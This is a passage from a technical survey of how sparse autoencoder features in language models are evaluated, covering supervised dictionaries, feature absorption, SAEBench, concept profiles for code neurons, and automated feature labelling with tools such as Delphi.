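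The list of descriptions is flexible. The 2024 version includes groups of up to ten names, and there are about 5 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten names out of 216. A feature that fires for eight unrelated names can get a perfect score. Some groups do make sense, though. One feature fired when the indirect object's name began with E, and on ordinary web text it fired just before words beginning with E.

### Occlusion and over-splitting

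Makelov and colleagues found two ways in which the SAEs departed from the attributes, the first of which they call occlusion. At one attention head, the activations that determine where the head attends contain information about both names. Removing either name's information changes the logit difference by about 0.5, so the model uses both. Yet the SAEs found features mostly for the indirect object. With the best settings, about 85% of names had a feature for "this name is the indirect object" with an F1 of at least 0.5. For the subject, no settings gave more than about 10%, or 22 names. These SAEs had up to 8,192 features, far more than the supervised dictionary needs.

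The likely cause is that the vectors for the indirect object are slightly longer. As the team subtracted a larger fraction of those vectors from the activations, SAEs found more subject features. The team also built artificial activations from random vectors with the same difference in length. SAEs missed many of the shorter vectors at an F1 threshold of 0.9, but not at lower thresholds. The gap in GPT-2 Small was already large at 0.5, so length may not be the whole explanation.

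Over-splitting is the opposite problem. The order attribute has only two values, but SAEs often divided it among ten or more features. Each feature fired on a small set of sentences with the same order, and these sets had no clear meaning. Such features get low F1 scores individually even if together they identify the order perfectly. The same applies to the four features in the chess example that each detected the knight on f3 in only some of the positions where it occurred.

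SAEs trained with other seeds or other data split the attribute in ways that were more similar than chance, so the splitting isn't just noise from training. Splitting can even lower the training loss. Makelov and colleagues made artificial data from two overlapping clusters, for which the obvious solution is one feature per cluster. An SAE with 1,000 suitably chosen random features had a lower training loss than the best two-feature SAE, at every sparsity penalty they tried and even with unlimited data.

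Occlusion is the more serious failure because the SAE misses information that the model uses. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that over-splitting could mean that the attribute is a poor unit for describing the activations sparsely.

### The same sentences with other attributes

Other attributes can describe the same sentences equally completely. Makelov and colleagues also tried tying each name's role to its position, and simply listing the three names in the order they appear. The last column of the table is calculated here for an imaginary feature that fires exactly when Mary is the indirect object, assuming that both orders are equally common:

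| Attributes | Values for the example sentence | Feature functions | Best F1 for the Mary feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, subject, order | Mary; John; indirect object first | 434 | 1.00 |
| Indirect object with position, subject with position | Mary, first; John, second | 864 | 0.67 |
| First, second and third name | Mary; John; John | 648 | 0.50 |

The first two sets of attributes give almost the same reconstructions, because each role-and-position vector can include half of the order vector. So they would do about equally well on the reconstruction test. But with the second set, the same learned feature drops from a perfect match to a mediocre one, and changing the order means replacing two vectors instead of one.

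The third set reconstructs the activations poorly, even though the three names determine everything about the sentence. This is probably because the dictionary can only add vectors. Let h(John) and h(Mary) be what the third name contributes to the model's signal for whether the indirect object comes first or second. It comes first in "Mary, John, John" and second in "Mary, John, Mary". These sentences differ only in the third name, so h(John) − h(Mary) must equal the difference in signal between the two orders. Comparing "John, Mary, Mary" with "John, Mary, John" shows that h(Mary) − h(John) must equal the same difference. Both can be true only if the difference is zero, so this dictionary can't represent the order. Linear probes in Othello had a similar problem with black and white labels.

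The supervised dictionary has to pass its own tests before it can serve as a benchmark. This requirement rules out the list of names, but it doesn't settle the choice between the first two sets or guarantee that an SAE will use either one. Makelov and colleagues think that their SAEs mostly learned features for small, overlapping groups of names. If a feature fires for Mary and one other equally common name, its F1 for Mary is only 0.67, but two such features can together identify Mary. This combination earns credit on the control test because the test ignores what individual features mean.

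### Effort per task

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that finding good attributes may take substantial work for each task, and that the work grows with the task's complexity and the number of attributes. Wang's team had already done much of this work for the indirect-object task. Few tasks have been studied this way, and attributes are much harder to list for open-ended text than for sentences made from a template.

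They reply that researchers can test a few attributes at a few locations. In the first of the 2025 version's two examples, GPT-2 Small reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to the year 17" and should continue with a later year. The only attribute is the starting year, and the locations are the outputs of seven attention heads. Swapping as few as two SAE features gave the reference prediction 90% of the time, compared with 38% without an edit. However, the seven heads came from another published study of the same task, so the saved effort depended on earlier work.

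The second example is better evidence because the team invented the task. A small model trained on children's stories reads that a child loves an animal, such as cats, and a sport, such as football, and "so" loves "both". The attributes are the animal and the sport, and the only location is the last layer at the word "both". When the team edited the animal with the supervised dictionary, the model ranked the new animal above the five others 73% of the time, compared with 77% when the team copied the real activations from a sentence with that animal. SAEs trained on the model's general training data could not match the supervised edits, even with eight features.

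A small test like this is therefore feasible without a full account of the model. But it covers only a small part of what the model does, and the template fixes the attributes in advance. Makelov and colleagues admit that both examples are contrived. For open-ended tasks, they suggest starting from methods that generate many concept vectors.

### Finding the locations automatically

Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *SAGE*, automated the search for locations. They start with pairs of sentences that differ in one attribute, such as the indirect object. For each connection between two attention heads, they want to know how the logit difference would change if the connection carried the activation from the other sentence. Measuring this directly takes a separate run of the model for every connection. Attribution patching estimates it for all connections at once:

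change ≈ (e₂ − e₁) × ½ × (slope₁ + slope₂)

Here e₁ and e₂ are the activations on the two sentences, and each slope is how fast the logit difference changes with the activation on that sentence. If a single activation rises by 0.4 and the slopes are −2 and −1, the estimated change is 0.4 × (−1.5) = −0.6. The team averaged the estimates over 250 sentence pairs and kept the connections with the largest effects. As a check, they replaced each activation on those connections with its average and discarded groups that had too little effect.

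The method also removes the need to train a separate SAE for each location. Public SAEs usually work on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. To describe the output of one head, the method takes the features active in the residual stream, keeps those that point in a similar direction to the head's output, and fits new weights for them. These weights replace the activation values that the SAE computed, so the scores reflect the SAE's directions more than its complete features.

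On the indirect object task in GPT-2 Small, the supervised dictionary scored above 0.95 on both reconstruction tests, and over 90% of its edits succeeded. Two public SAEs, with about 32,000 and 128,000 features, did worse, and even 16 feature edits mostly failed to change the subject or the order. This agrees with what Makelov and colleagues found for SAEs trained on web text.

These sentences were simpler than the earlier ones, which makes the supervised dictionary's high scores less impressive. Venhoff and colleagues used only ten names and two training templates with fixed wording, so their 10,000 training sentences include at most 360 distinct sentences. The test template used the same ten names.

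The team then applied the method to a second task on three models: GPT-2 Small, Pythia 70M and Gemma-2-2B. The prompt contains a pattern such as "Mary, John, Mary, John" and later "Mary, John," again, which the model should continue with "Mary". The attributes are the two names and the type of pattern. Supervised dictionaries scored above 0.9 on the reconstruction tests, and over 80% of their edits succeeded. On Gemma-2-2B, edits using 16 SAE features changed the predicted name as intended 40–50% of the time. Edits using only two features succeeded 25% of the time with an SAE of about 65,000 features, compared with about 5% for one of 16,000.

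Automatic selection can change what an edit to the subject measures. At some locations the search found, replacing the subject made GPT-2 Small predict a general word such as "the" instead of a name. Venhoff and colleagues explain that their search selected locations by their effect on the logit difference, whereas Makelov's team had mostly edited the subject in heads that suppress the repeated name.

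### What people still decide

Venhoff and colleagues call their approach fully automated, but people still choose the attributes, their possible values and the sentence templates. For the indirect-object task, the team reused the three attributes from Wang's study, so this test depends on prior knowledge of the task, although the search for locations does not. The second task also relies on a known mechanism, because researchers had already found heads that continue repeated patterns.

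People also choose what to measure, which here was the logit difference between two particular words. This measure works only if the correct answer and the main alternative are both single words. The team searched only attention heads, and only from the last attribute word onwards. They considered 300 connections in the two smaller models and 1,600 in Gemma-2-2B, and dropped groups with less than 60% of the average effect. Other cut-offs could select other locations and give different scores. SAGE thus saves most of the work of tracing a model's internal computation, but people still have to decide which variables a task has.

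### Attributes taken from facts

For some kinds of text, researchers can look up the variables. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built from facts about five types of entity: cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. A city, for example, has a country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude. The benchmark has 23 attributes and 6,828 entities, which came from existing datasets. People still chose the types and attributes and needed 420 prompt templates, but one list of attributes covers thousands of entities.

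The test asks whether a method can change one fact without changing the others. Suppose a method has identified some features as representing a city's continent. Huang and colleagues run the model on "Paris is in the continent of", but set those features to the values they have for Tokyo. The answer should change from Europe to Asia. They then make the same change in "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be French. The Cause score is the share of successful changes to the target attribute, and the Iso score is the share of answers about other attributes that stay correct. The final score is their average:

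Disentangle = ½ × (Cause + Iso)

On Meta's Llama2-7B, SAE features scored 48.6% on new entities and 46.8% on new prompts. The best method, which learns a small set of directions by training directly on both goals, scored 60.1% and 65.6%. If the model already answers every prompt correctly, an edit that does nothing gets an Iso of 100% and a Cause of about 0%, for a final score of about 50%. An average near 50% therefore shows little by itself, so readers need to see Iso and Cause separately. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to SAEs, because their reconstruction errors can disturb the model's other answers, while the other methods can convert activations to features and back without loss.

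Facts provide reliable labels, but they don't show which variables the model uses. Makelov and colleagues raise this concern about RAVEL and the board state properties for chess and Othello. The RAVEL results suggest that the concern matters, because none of the five supervised methods could cleanly separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude. These methods were trained with the correct labels, so the model may store each pair together, and an SAE that fails on the same pairs may be an accurate description of the model.

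The choice of location could also explain a poor result. Huang and colleagues edited only the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name, although the model may spread an attribute over several tokens or layers. A search like SAGE's could look for better locations, but it would still use the attributes the researchers had chosen.

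## Short programs that test properties of text and code

Researchers who generate their own sentences know every label in advance. Ordinary text has no labels, but a program can compute some of them from the characters alone, such as which alphabet a word uses or which letter it starts with. For code, a parser (a program that works out grammatical structure) can also distinguish loops from comments. These properties are a small part of what a language model represents, and the results depend on the texts researchers choose as well as on the labeling rule.

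### Proxies for Arabic, DNA and base64

In work published in 2023, Anthropic researchers checked a few features of their early SAE in detail against hand-written rules they called proxies. The features seemed to respond to Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing computer data with 64 ordinary characters.

Each proxy compares how likely a string s would be if it belonged to the category with how likely it is in the training text as a whole:

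proxy(s) = log [ P(s | category) / P(s) ]

A score above zero means the string is more typical of the category than of text in general. To estimate P(s), the researchers multiplied the frequencies of the tokens (words or word fragments) in the string. They treated DNA as a random series of the letters A, T, C and G, each with a probability of 1/4. For base64, they gave each allowed character a probability of 1/64 and any other character 10⁻¹⁰. Arabic and Hebrew were simpler because each script has its own range of character codes.

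Suppose the tokens "TGG" and "AGT" each make up one in a million tokens of the training text. The string "TGGAGT" has a probability of (1/4)⁶, or about 0.00024, as DNA and 10⁻¹² as ordinary text, so its score is about 19. If someone writes "TGG AGT" instead, and the space gets the same penalty as a forbidden character in base64, the score drops to about −4 and the rule no longer counts the string as DNA.

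The researchers then calculated the correlation between each feature's activation and its proxy, where 1 would be a perfect match:

| Feature | Correlation with its proxy |
|---|---|
| DNA | 0.80 |
| Arabic script | 0.74 |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 |
| Base64 | 0.38 |

### Low scores for good features

The base64 feature had the lowest correlation with its proxy, but Anthropic's researchers attributed this mostly to the proxy. It counted hexadecimal strings as base64 because they contain only digits and the letters A to F, all of which base64 allows. The SAE had a separate feature for hexadecimal.

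The DNA proxy was too narrow. In the random examples where it disagreed with the feature, the feature identified DNA correctly in all but two cases, and the proxy had failed because of a space or punctuation. The feature also fired on the punctuation in "5'-TCT", just before the DNA began. Switching the feature off made the model worse at predicting the letters that followed, so firing early was useful.

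For Arabic, some of the mismatch came from the feature. Arabic made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired, and 98% of those on which it fired strongly. But the feature did not fire on several examples of the prefix "al-", Arabic for "the". Another Arabic feature fired in exactly those places.

After seeing the scores, the researchers read the disagreements to decide what was at fault. That is reasonable for DNA, which anyone can recognise, but it could also let them excuse a poor feature. A stricter test would correct the proxies by allowing spaces in DNA and excluding hexadecimal from base64, and then score them on new text. The researchers also said they had picked features that were easy to test, and gave text about fantasy games as an example of a topic for which a simple proxy would be hard to define.

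### The letter feature that skips "short"

A word's first letter is much less open to dispute. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, used this property to test hundreds of public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. They included only tokens made of English letters, with or without a leading space. For each letter they trained a linear probe, then picked the SAE feature whose direction was closest to the probe's. No SAE did as well as the probes.

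One SAE had a feature that detected words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most such words but not on "short", where a feature for variants of "short" fired instead.

The rule could hardly be wrong here, since "short" does start with S. The model wasn't the problem either, because it could spell the word and the probe classified it correctly. To find out which features the model used to identify the letter, Chanin and colleagues prompted it for the word's first letter and switched off one SAE feature at a time. The "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the answer. Its direction overlapped only slightly with the probe for S, about a fifth as much as the main S feature did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activations. When the team removed the part of its direction that overlapped with the probe,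 switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect.

This is absorption, a fault in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. Looking only at the inputs that activate the S feature would not reveal the ones it misses. The Arabic feature's failure to activate on "al-" may have been an earlier example.

*Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* trained SAEs on models of artificial languages with exact grammars. Switching features off was important to the test because some features that correlated with a property of the input had no causal effect on the model's computation.

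### Why training rewards the gap

Bloom argued that the training penalty on active features favours combined features in Othello, and it favours absorption for the same reason. An SAE with clean features for "short" and "starts with S" has to activate both whenever the word "short" appears. It can get an equally accurate reconstruction with one fewer active feature by adding the S direction to the "short" feature and leaving the S feature inactive on that word.

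Chanin and colleagues proved this for a simple case with a general property and a specific one that never occurs without it. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. The penalty from the two features is then

penalty = p_both × (2 − δ) + p_general

Here p_both is the share of inputs with both properties, and p_general is the share with only the general one. If the general property holds in 25% of inputs and the specific one in 5%, then p_both is 0.05 and p_general is 0.20. The penalty falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with complete absorption, so training favours absorption.

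The team also trained a small SAE on artificial data with these frequencies. It learned one clean feature for each property when the properties occurred independently, but absorption appeared when the specific property occurred only together with the general one. If the general property also varied in strength, its feature sometimes still fired on examples with both properties, but only weakly.

The same argument applies whenever one property implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal". First letters are convenient to test because a program can label the whole vocabulary by them, but the results can't show how common absorption is for properties of meaning.

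### From a discovery to a score

To compare SAEs, the team measures absorption as a rate. For each letter, they identify the main features by starting with the best one and adding another if it raises the F1 score of a probe on the selected features by more than 0.03. This allows for harmless splits, such as separate features for capital and lowercase L. They then take the words that the full probe classifies correctly but that activate none of the main features. A word counts as absorbed if the feature with the largest effect on the model's answer meets two conditions: its cosine similarity with the probe's direction is above 0.025, and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than that of the next feature. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

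Chanin and colleagues set all three thresholds by inspecting the data. For each threshold, they also gave a range of values that they expect to produce similar results, such as 0.01 to 0.05 for the rise in F1, which makes the choices easier to judge. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, and more often in wider and sparser ones.

The rate is probably too low because it leaves out words on which the main feature fires weakly and words for which several features share the absorbed direction. It also can't be used after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the end of the prompt, so changing features at the word has little effect.

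### A shared suite

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) combines the first-letter test with several others. One script runs the whole suite, and scoring an SAE takes about an hour after a setup of under two hours. The paper compares more than 200 SAEs. Wider SAEs reconstructed activations better but had more absorption in every SAE design, though only slightly more in the nested one.

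The suite measures absorption differently. Instead of switching features off, it calculates how much each one contributes to the letter's direction in the activations:

absorption = other features' contribution / (other features' contribution + main features' contribution)

The suite averages this score over all words that the probe classifies correctly. The score works at every layer and includes partial absorption. If the main feature contributes 1 unit on a word and other features contribute 3, the new score for that word is 0.75, whereas the old method would not count the word because the main feature fired. Absorption figures from the two methods are therefore not comparable.

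The new method also has settings that can exclude features whose directions overlap little with the letter's direction, but the published values turn these settings off. Any active feature that points even slightly towards the letter's direction can therefore count as absorbing the letter, so some of the measured absorption could be accidental overlap between directions.

### The choices that the suite freezes

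A shared suite removes many of the differences that made earlier scores hard to compare, because teams testing new SAEs use the same words, datasets and thresholds. Karvonen and colleagues also required every metric to be deterministic, but in Chanin's 2026 reruns some scores varied considerably with the random seed, so a metric can be noisy even when its full specification is published.

The suite also turns one team's decisions into the standard. Some of them are:

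| Test | What the suite fixes |
|---|---|
| First letters | English letters only; 80% of words for training and 20% for testing; a rise in F1 of 0.03 for an extra main feature |
| Detecting labelled concepts | 35 yes/no tasks from five datasets; texts cut to 128 tokens |
| Removing an unwanted association | Gender and profession in pairs such as professor and nurse; sentiment and product type in pairs such as books and CDs |
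| Changing one fact about an entity | Cities and Nobel laureates, with three attributes each |

Small details can affect what a test measures. For code files, the task is to identify the programming language. The suite skips the first 150 characters of each file, which the team calls a crude attempt to avoid licence notices, but many notices are longer. If some licences are more common in one language than in another, a feature for legal text could get credit for recognising the language. Every run of the suite would repeat this error, so agreement between runs would not reveal it.

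Other researchers reuse these choices. *Tree SAE* (2026) used the first-letter test with the 0.03 threshold and a setup similar to the suite's, and counted a feature as representing a letter only if its F1 score was above 0.4. Using the same threshold makes results easier to compare, but those results can't show whether the conclusions would hold at a different one.

The results also depend on the model. The tests with labelled concepts gave substantially different patterns on the much smaller Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the small model represents spelling, professions and demographics less well. They also acknowledge that these tests cover only concepts with reliable labels, and so only a fraction of each SAE's features.

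### Choosing the code around a loop

*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) treats the choice of inputs as part of the measurement. Its method reads a model's neurons directly, without an SAE, to find which ones respond to a concept such as Python's for loop. Wilam divides this measurement into stimuli (the inputs shown to the model) and arithmetic (the rule that turns the activations into one number per neuron). A parser can determine with certainty whether code contains a for loop, but the researcher still has to decide which loops to show the model.

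Researchers usually write a few templates or collect real examples from a corpus. With templates, every loop has the same surroundings, and the result may depend on them. With a corpus, the surroundings vary, but nobody controls or records how. Wilam proposes a declared distribution, a written list of the factors around the loop and how often each value occurs:

| | Template | Corpus sample | Declared distribution |
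|---|---|---|---|
| The for loop | Fixed | Present but uncontrolled | Fixed |
| Names, nesting, length and nearby code | Fixed or absent | Uncontrolled | Drawn at rates measured in real code, and recorded |
| The word "for" in other roles | Rarely included | Uncontrolled | A separate set of prompts |
| A repeat of the test | The same prompts | Another sample | A second set of prompts, which measures the noise |

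Wilam measured the rates in about 253,000 Python files and generated three kinds of prompts for the code model OpenCoder-1.5B. Set A contains for loops. Set B contains the word "for" elsewhere, such as in comments, strings and names. Set C is ordinary code, and shows how each neuron normally behaves. If a neuron's activation is x, and its average and spread on set C at the same kind of position are μ and σ, then

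z = (x − μ) / σ

profile = average z on set A − average z on set B

Suppose a neuron's activation normally averages 3 with a spread of 0.5. If it averages 5 on "for" loops and 4 on other uses of "for" (set B), its z values are 4 and 2, and its profile value is the difference, 2. Subtracting the z value for set B removes the response to the word itself, leaving the response to its use as a loop.

### How much the inputs changed the readings

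Wilam generated the prompts for 188 Python constructs twice, with different names and surroundings each time. The two profiles of a construct were nearly identical, with a median cosine similarity of 0.986. Wilam uses the distance between them as the unit of noise.

Changing the proportions of the recorded factors had a larger effect, moving the profile by a median of 2.34 noise units and by less than one unit for only four constructs. A reading therefore depends on the mixture of inputs, much as an F1 score depends on the rule. The change was still moderate in absolute terms, with a median similarity to the original profile of about 0.91. The noise unit is also small because both sets of prompts used the same eight basic shapes for each construct, a limitation that Wilam acknowledges. With new shapes, the noise would probably be higher and the median shift of 2.34 lower.

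Sets A and B were supposed to contain similar accompanying statements, with the frequency of each differing by at most 0.15. For the eight constructs that Wilam could check, the largest differences exceeded this limit, ranging from 0.19 to 0.68. Correcting the mismatch moved the profile of the for loop by 2.95 noise units and that of the "with" statement by 5.50, so the uncorrected profiles partly describe the code that accompanies these statements.

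Length affected few neurons for most constructs, but it affected 49% of neurons for the "for" loop and 55% for "with". Some of this effect arose because adding code before a loop moved the loop into a later part of the prompt, where Wilam used a different μ and σ. Keeping those values fixed reduced the shares to 31% and 40%. Because changing the stimuli also changed which μ and σ were used, the two effects are hard to separate completely.

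The results also depended on how the concept was defined. Python uses "for" both in loops and in comprehensions, which build a list in one line. Wilam compared the 5% of neurons that responded most strongly to each use. About 25% overlapped, compared with 5% by chance and 87% between two sets of prompts for the same loop. A program that searched for the word "for" would have merged these two uses, even though their top neurons mostly differ. Indented and unindented loops also shared only about half of their top neurons, partly because the word becomes a different token in each case.

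Because Wilam recorded every choice, other researchers can question the mixture and calculate some alternatives without running the model again. Wilam released the prompts and code but not the full activations, which take up about 2,000 gigabytes. Wilam also had to redo the checks once, after finding that the software had matched some activations to the wrong prompts. Fixing this lowered the median share of length-sensitive neurons from 3.9% to 2.4%.

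Generated code still differs from real code in ways that the list of factors misses. In one prompt, a loop assigns each "newpath" from "closing_brace_pos". Both names may be common in Python, but a programmer would be unlikely to combine them. Wilam did not compare the generated prompts with real code, and tested only one model and one programming language.

The method covers many concepts at once because its list of concepts comes from Python's grammar. Wilam could build prompts for 188 of 206 grammatical constructs and built-in names, but 19 of those 188 failed a later check, mostly because the model's tokens didn't line up with the construct. A different language would need a new list and a new generator.

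### Where short programs stop

English has no exact grammar that a parser can apply in the same way. Wilam suggests using a tagger, a program that assigns grammatical roles to words. But taggers usually learn from sentences labelled by people, and taggers make mistakes, so even basic labels such as part of speech are no longer exact.

Irony is much harder to detect with a short program because the same words can be sincere or ironic. "Lovely weather" can be sincere on a sunny day and ironic in a storm. Deception is also difficult, since whether a false statement is deceptive depends on what the speaker believes and intends. A program that searches for words such as "lie" and "trick" will find discussions of deception but miss successful lies, which don't contain such clues. Researchers can write deceptive statements themselves, but this is again a use of templates, and a feature that matches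 the labels may respond to the style of the examples rather than to deception.

Chanin and colleagues say it is especially important for a feature to catch every case of bias or deceptive behaviour. A feature that detects 95% of deceptive statements with no false alarms has an F1 score of 0.97, yet the 5% it misses could all be the same kind of deception. To find this out, researchers need labels for statements that do not activate the feature. For irony and deception, those labels have to come from people or another language model.

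## Letting language models write the labels

Language models can label texts for irony or deception, and they can also propose which property a learned feature represents. In automated labelling, one language model (the explainer) reads texts on which a feature fires and writes a description of what they have in common. Another (the scorer) reads the description and predicts where the feature fires in other texts. The closer these predictions are to the real activations, the higher the description's score. The description replaces a hand-written feature function, and the scorer replaces the program that applies it. Writing a description can cost a fraction of a cent, so researchers can label millions of features. It is harder to know whether the scores can be trusted, and one way to test the method is to try it on functions whose definitions people already know.

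### Predicting every token

In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI applied this method to the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron and then, seeing only the description, predicted the neuron's activation on every token of some new text. The score is the correlation between the real activations a and the predictions p over all tokens:

r = Σ (a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ (a − ā)² × Σ (p − p̄)²]

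Here ā and p̄ are the averages, and a score of 1 is a perfect match.

EleutherAI, a research group that builds open-source labelling tools, gives the example of a feature that fires on the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". In a test with invented numbers, the texts are "don't stop now" and "the bus stop", and the feature's activation is 8 on the first "stop" and 0 on the other five words. If the description is just "the word 'stop'", the scorer predicts 10 for both stops and 0 for the other words, and the correlation between predicted and actual activations is 0.63. Without "the bus stop", the correlation would be 1. Researchers usually test on a mixture of random texts and the texts that activate a feature most strongly. Few random texts contain "stop", so this description would probably get a very high score.

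Most real scores were low. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, report that only about 1,000 of the neurons scored 0.8 or more. They warn that a high score may reflect the scorer's skill at spotting patterns rather than the quality of the description.

### How Delphi describes a feature

Predicting a number for every token is slow and expensive. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, replaced this task with simpler yes/no questions. Their software, now called Delphi, is a standard tool for labelling SAE features.

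The pipeline first runs the model and its SAE on 10 million tokens of web text and records where each feature fires. For each feature, it selects 40 passages of 32 tokens and marks the tokens on which the feature fires. The explainer, usually Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, receives these passages with the activation values and writes a short description of the feature. Features that do not fire in the 10 million tokens get no description, which was the case for 15% of the 131,000 features in one SAE.

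The description depends on which passages the explainer sees. For one feature, the passages with the strongest activations produced a description about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Passages from the whole range of activations showed that the feature also fired on "buff" and "Buffy", and accuracy on one of the tests below rose from 0.74 to 0.93. For another feature, the strongest passages were clearly about food and leftovers, but passages from the whole range led the explainer to write a vague description about prepositions and articles, and accuracy on the same test fell from 0.89 to 0.54. Across more than 500 features, using the whole range was slightly better on average.

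### Detection and fuzzing

In detection, the scorer sees the description and five unmarked passages and decides whether the feature fires anywhere in each one. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. Paulo and colleagues test each feature on 100 passages that activate it, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that don't. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

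Here are invented detection results for three descriptions of the "stop" feature, assuming the scorer applies each description perfectly. "Stop" follows "don't" in 60 of the 100 activating passages and "won't" in the other 40. One of the 100 random passages contains "stop" in another context.

| Description | Activating passages accepted | Random passages accepted | Accuracy | Accuracy if all 100 negatives contain "stop" |
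|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "stop" | 100 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.50 |
| "Stop" after "don't" | 60 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "Stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first description is too broad, but it scores almost as well as the correct one because random text contains few passages that could cause a false positive. The harder negatives in the last column reveal the problem. EleutherAI acknowledged this weakness in 2024 and proposed using passages that activate similar features as negatives, but its first attempt did not properly account for features that activate together.

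Detection and fuzzing scores can differ sharply. One feature was described as "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" in a formal tone. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the scorer recognised the right verbs once they were marked, but only 0.43 on detection, because many passages contain such verbs and the description didn't specify which ones activate the feature.

To find out which scores agree with human judgement, Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted particular passages. Fuzzing had the highest rank correlation with these ratings (0.69), followed by token-by-token simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). Comparing the description and the passages using a small text-embedding model did much worse (0.32), as did measuring whether the description helps a language model predict the passage (0.34).

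### Features that show in the output

Some features are easier to describe by their effect on what the model writes than by the texts that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation, but the texts that activate it share no simple pattern. Its detection score was 0.6, not far above chance.

For such features they propose intervention scoring. The explainer sees which words become more likely when the feature is amplified, and writes a description of them. The model then continues a set of prompts twice, once normally and once with the feature amplified. A scorer measures how probable the description is after reading each continuation:

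S = average of [log p(description | amplified text) − log p(description | normal text)]

Suppose, as an invented example, that the description "reputation" has a probability of 2% after the amplified text and 0.5% after the normal text. The difference in log probability is log 4, about 1.4. A very strong intervention could make the model repeat one word endlessly, which would be easy to describe but uninformative. The team therefore compares features at a fixed strength, defined by how much the intervention changes the model's predictions.

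Features from a trained SAE scored higher than random directions, and real descriptions scored higher than shuffled ones. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. A feature with a low fuzzing score may therefore still be meaningful, because the explainer may have described the inputs that activate it rather than its effect on the model's output.

### What a description costs

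In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated the cost of labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2:

| Method | Total | Cost per feature |
|---|---|---|
| New pipeline with Llama 3.1 | $1,300 | 0.09 cents |
| New pipeline with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $8,500 | 0.57 cents |
| Earlier methods | about $200,000 | 13 cents |

These totals seem to cover very little scoring. Per million features, EleutherAI's price list for Claude gives $3,400 for writing descriptions and $2,540 for testing each description on five passages. For 1.5 million features, the total is about $8,900, close to the headline figure.

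Five passages are too few to judge a single description. Paulo and colleagues later estimated the cost of scoring with 100 passages per feature. Fuzzing and detection together cost about 1.3 cents per feature with Llama, or $19,000 for 1.5 million features. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they cost about 12 cents per feature, or $176,000, almost as much as the earlier methods. Writing each description with Llama cost 0.02 cents. Most of the money therefore goes to checking descriptions, as it would with human labour.

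A more recent approach gives the explainer tools and lets it run its own experiments. In a 2026 study of such an agent, Parkhamchuk and Payne paid between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. At those rates, 1.5 million features would cost between $585,000 and $2.6 million.

### Nineteen failures in fifty

Parkhamchuk and Payne built the agent because they were dissatisfied with Delphi's descriptions. They read the descriptions of the first 50 features of an SAE for Gemma-2-2B and judged 19 of them, or 38%, to be failures:

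- Seven were too broad or too narrow.
- Seven described the input, although the feature seemed to be about the model's next word.
- Three were unclear or much too long.
- Two were wrong.

One wrong description was "short substrings" for a feature that fires on tokens ending in "u". One long description used 89 words for a pattern the researchers described in 14. The failure rate is a rough estimate because the two researchers made the judgements themselves and a sample of 50 has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way.

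The agent could look up weak activations, amplify the feature, and write new sentences to test a hypothesis. For comparison, experts in interpretability wrote their own descriptions using Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, where they could also test prompts and amplify features. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the automated descriptions and did the scoring. On the 27 features with scores for all three methods, the averages were:

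| Who wrote the description | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |

Averaged over all three tests, Delphi scored 84%, the agent 82% and the experts 68%, far behind the other two. The study's summary gives the same averages for Delphi and the agent but lists the experts at 58%, which is their score for detection alone.

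### What the experts' low score means

Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the quality of the SAE's features limits the scores, and that all three methods are near that limit. They call the evidence weak. It is even weaker for the experts, whose scores are too far below the others to be near the same limit. A better explanation is that the scorer had trouble applying the experts' descriptions.

For example, Delphi described one feature as "The phrase 'so far'", and this description scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's description covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. Every passage that fits Delphi's description also fits the expert's, and few random passages would contain the two extra phrases, so a scorer that applied both descriptions correctly should have given them similar scores. A program that searched for the three phrases would have applied the expert's description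 correctly.

The score therefore depends on how easily a particular language model can use a description, as well as on the description's accuracy. The experts had tried to cover weak activations, exceptions and effects on the model's output, which made their descriptions longer and more qualified. One expert correctly explained that a feature predicts a word related to applications, but this description scored 55% on detection, compared with 85.5% for Delphi's description of the input.

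The experts' descriptions may also have contained mistakes, and the sample of 27 features is small. Human descriptions don't always score badly, either. When Paulo and colleagues compared human descriptions of 100 features with Llama's, the median scores were nearly identical, at 0.75 and 0.76 for fuzzing and 0.74 for both on detection. The penalty seems to depend on how people write their descriptions rather than on human authorship itself.

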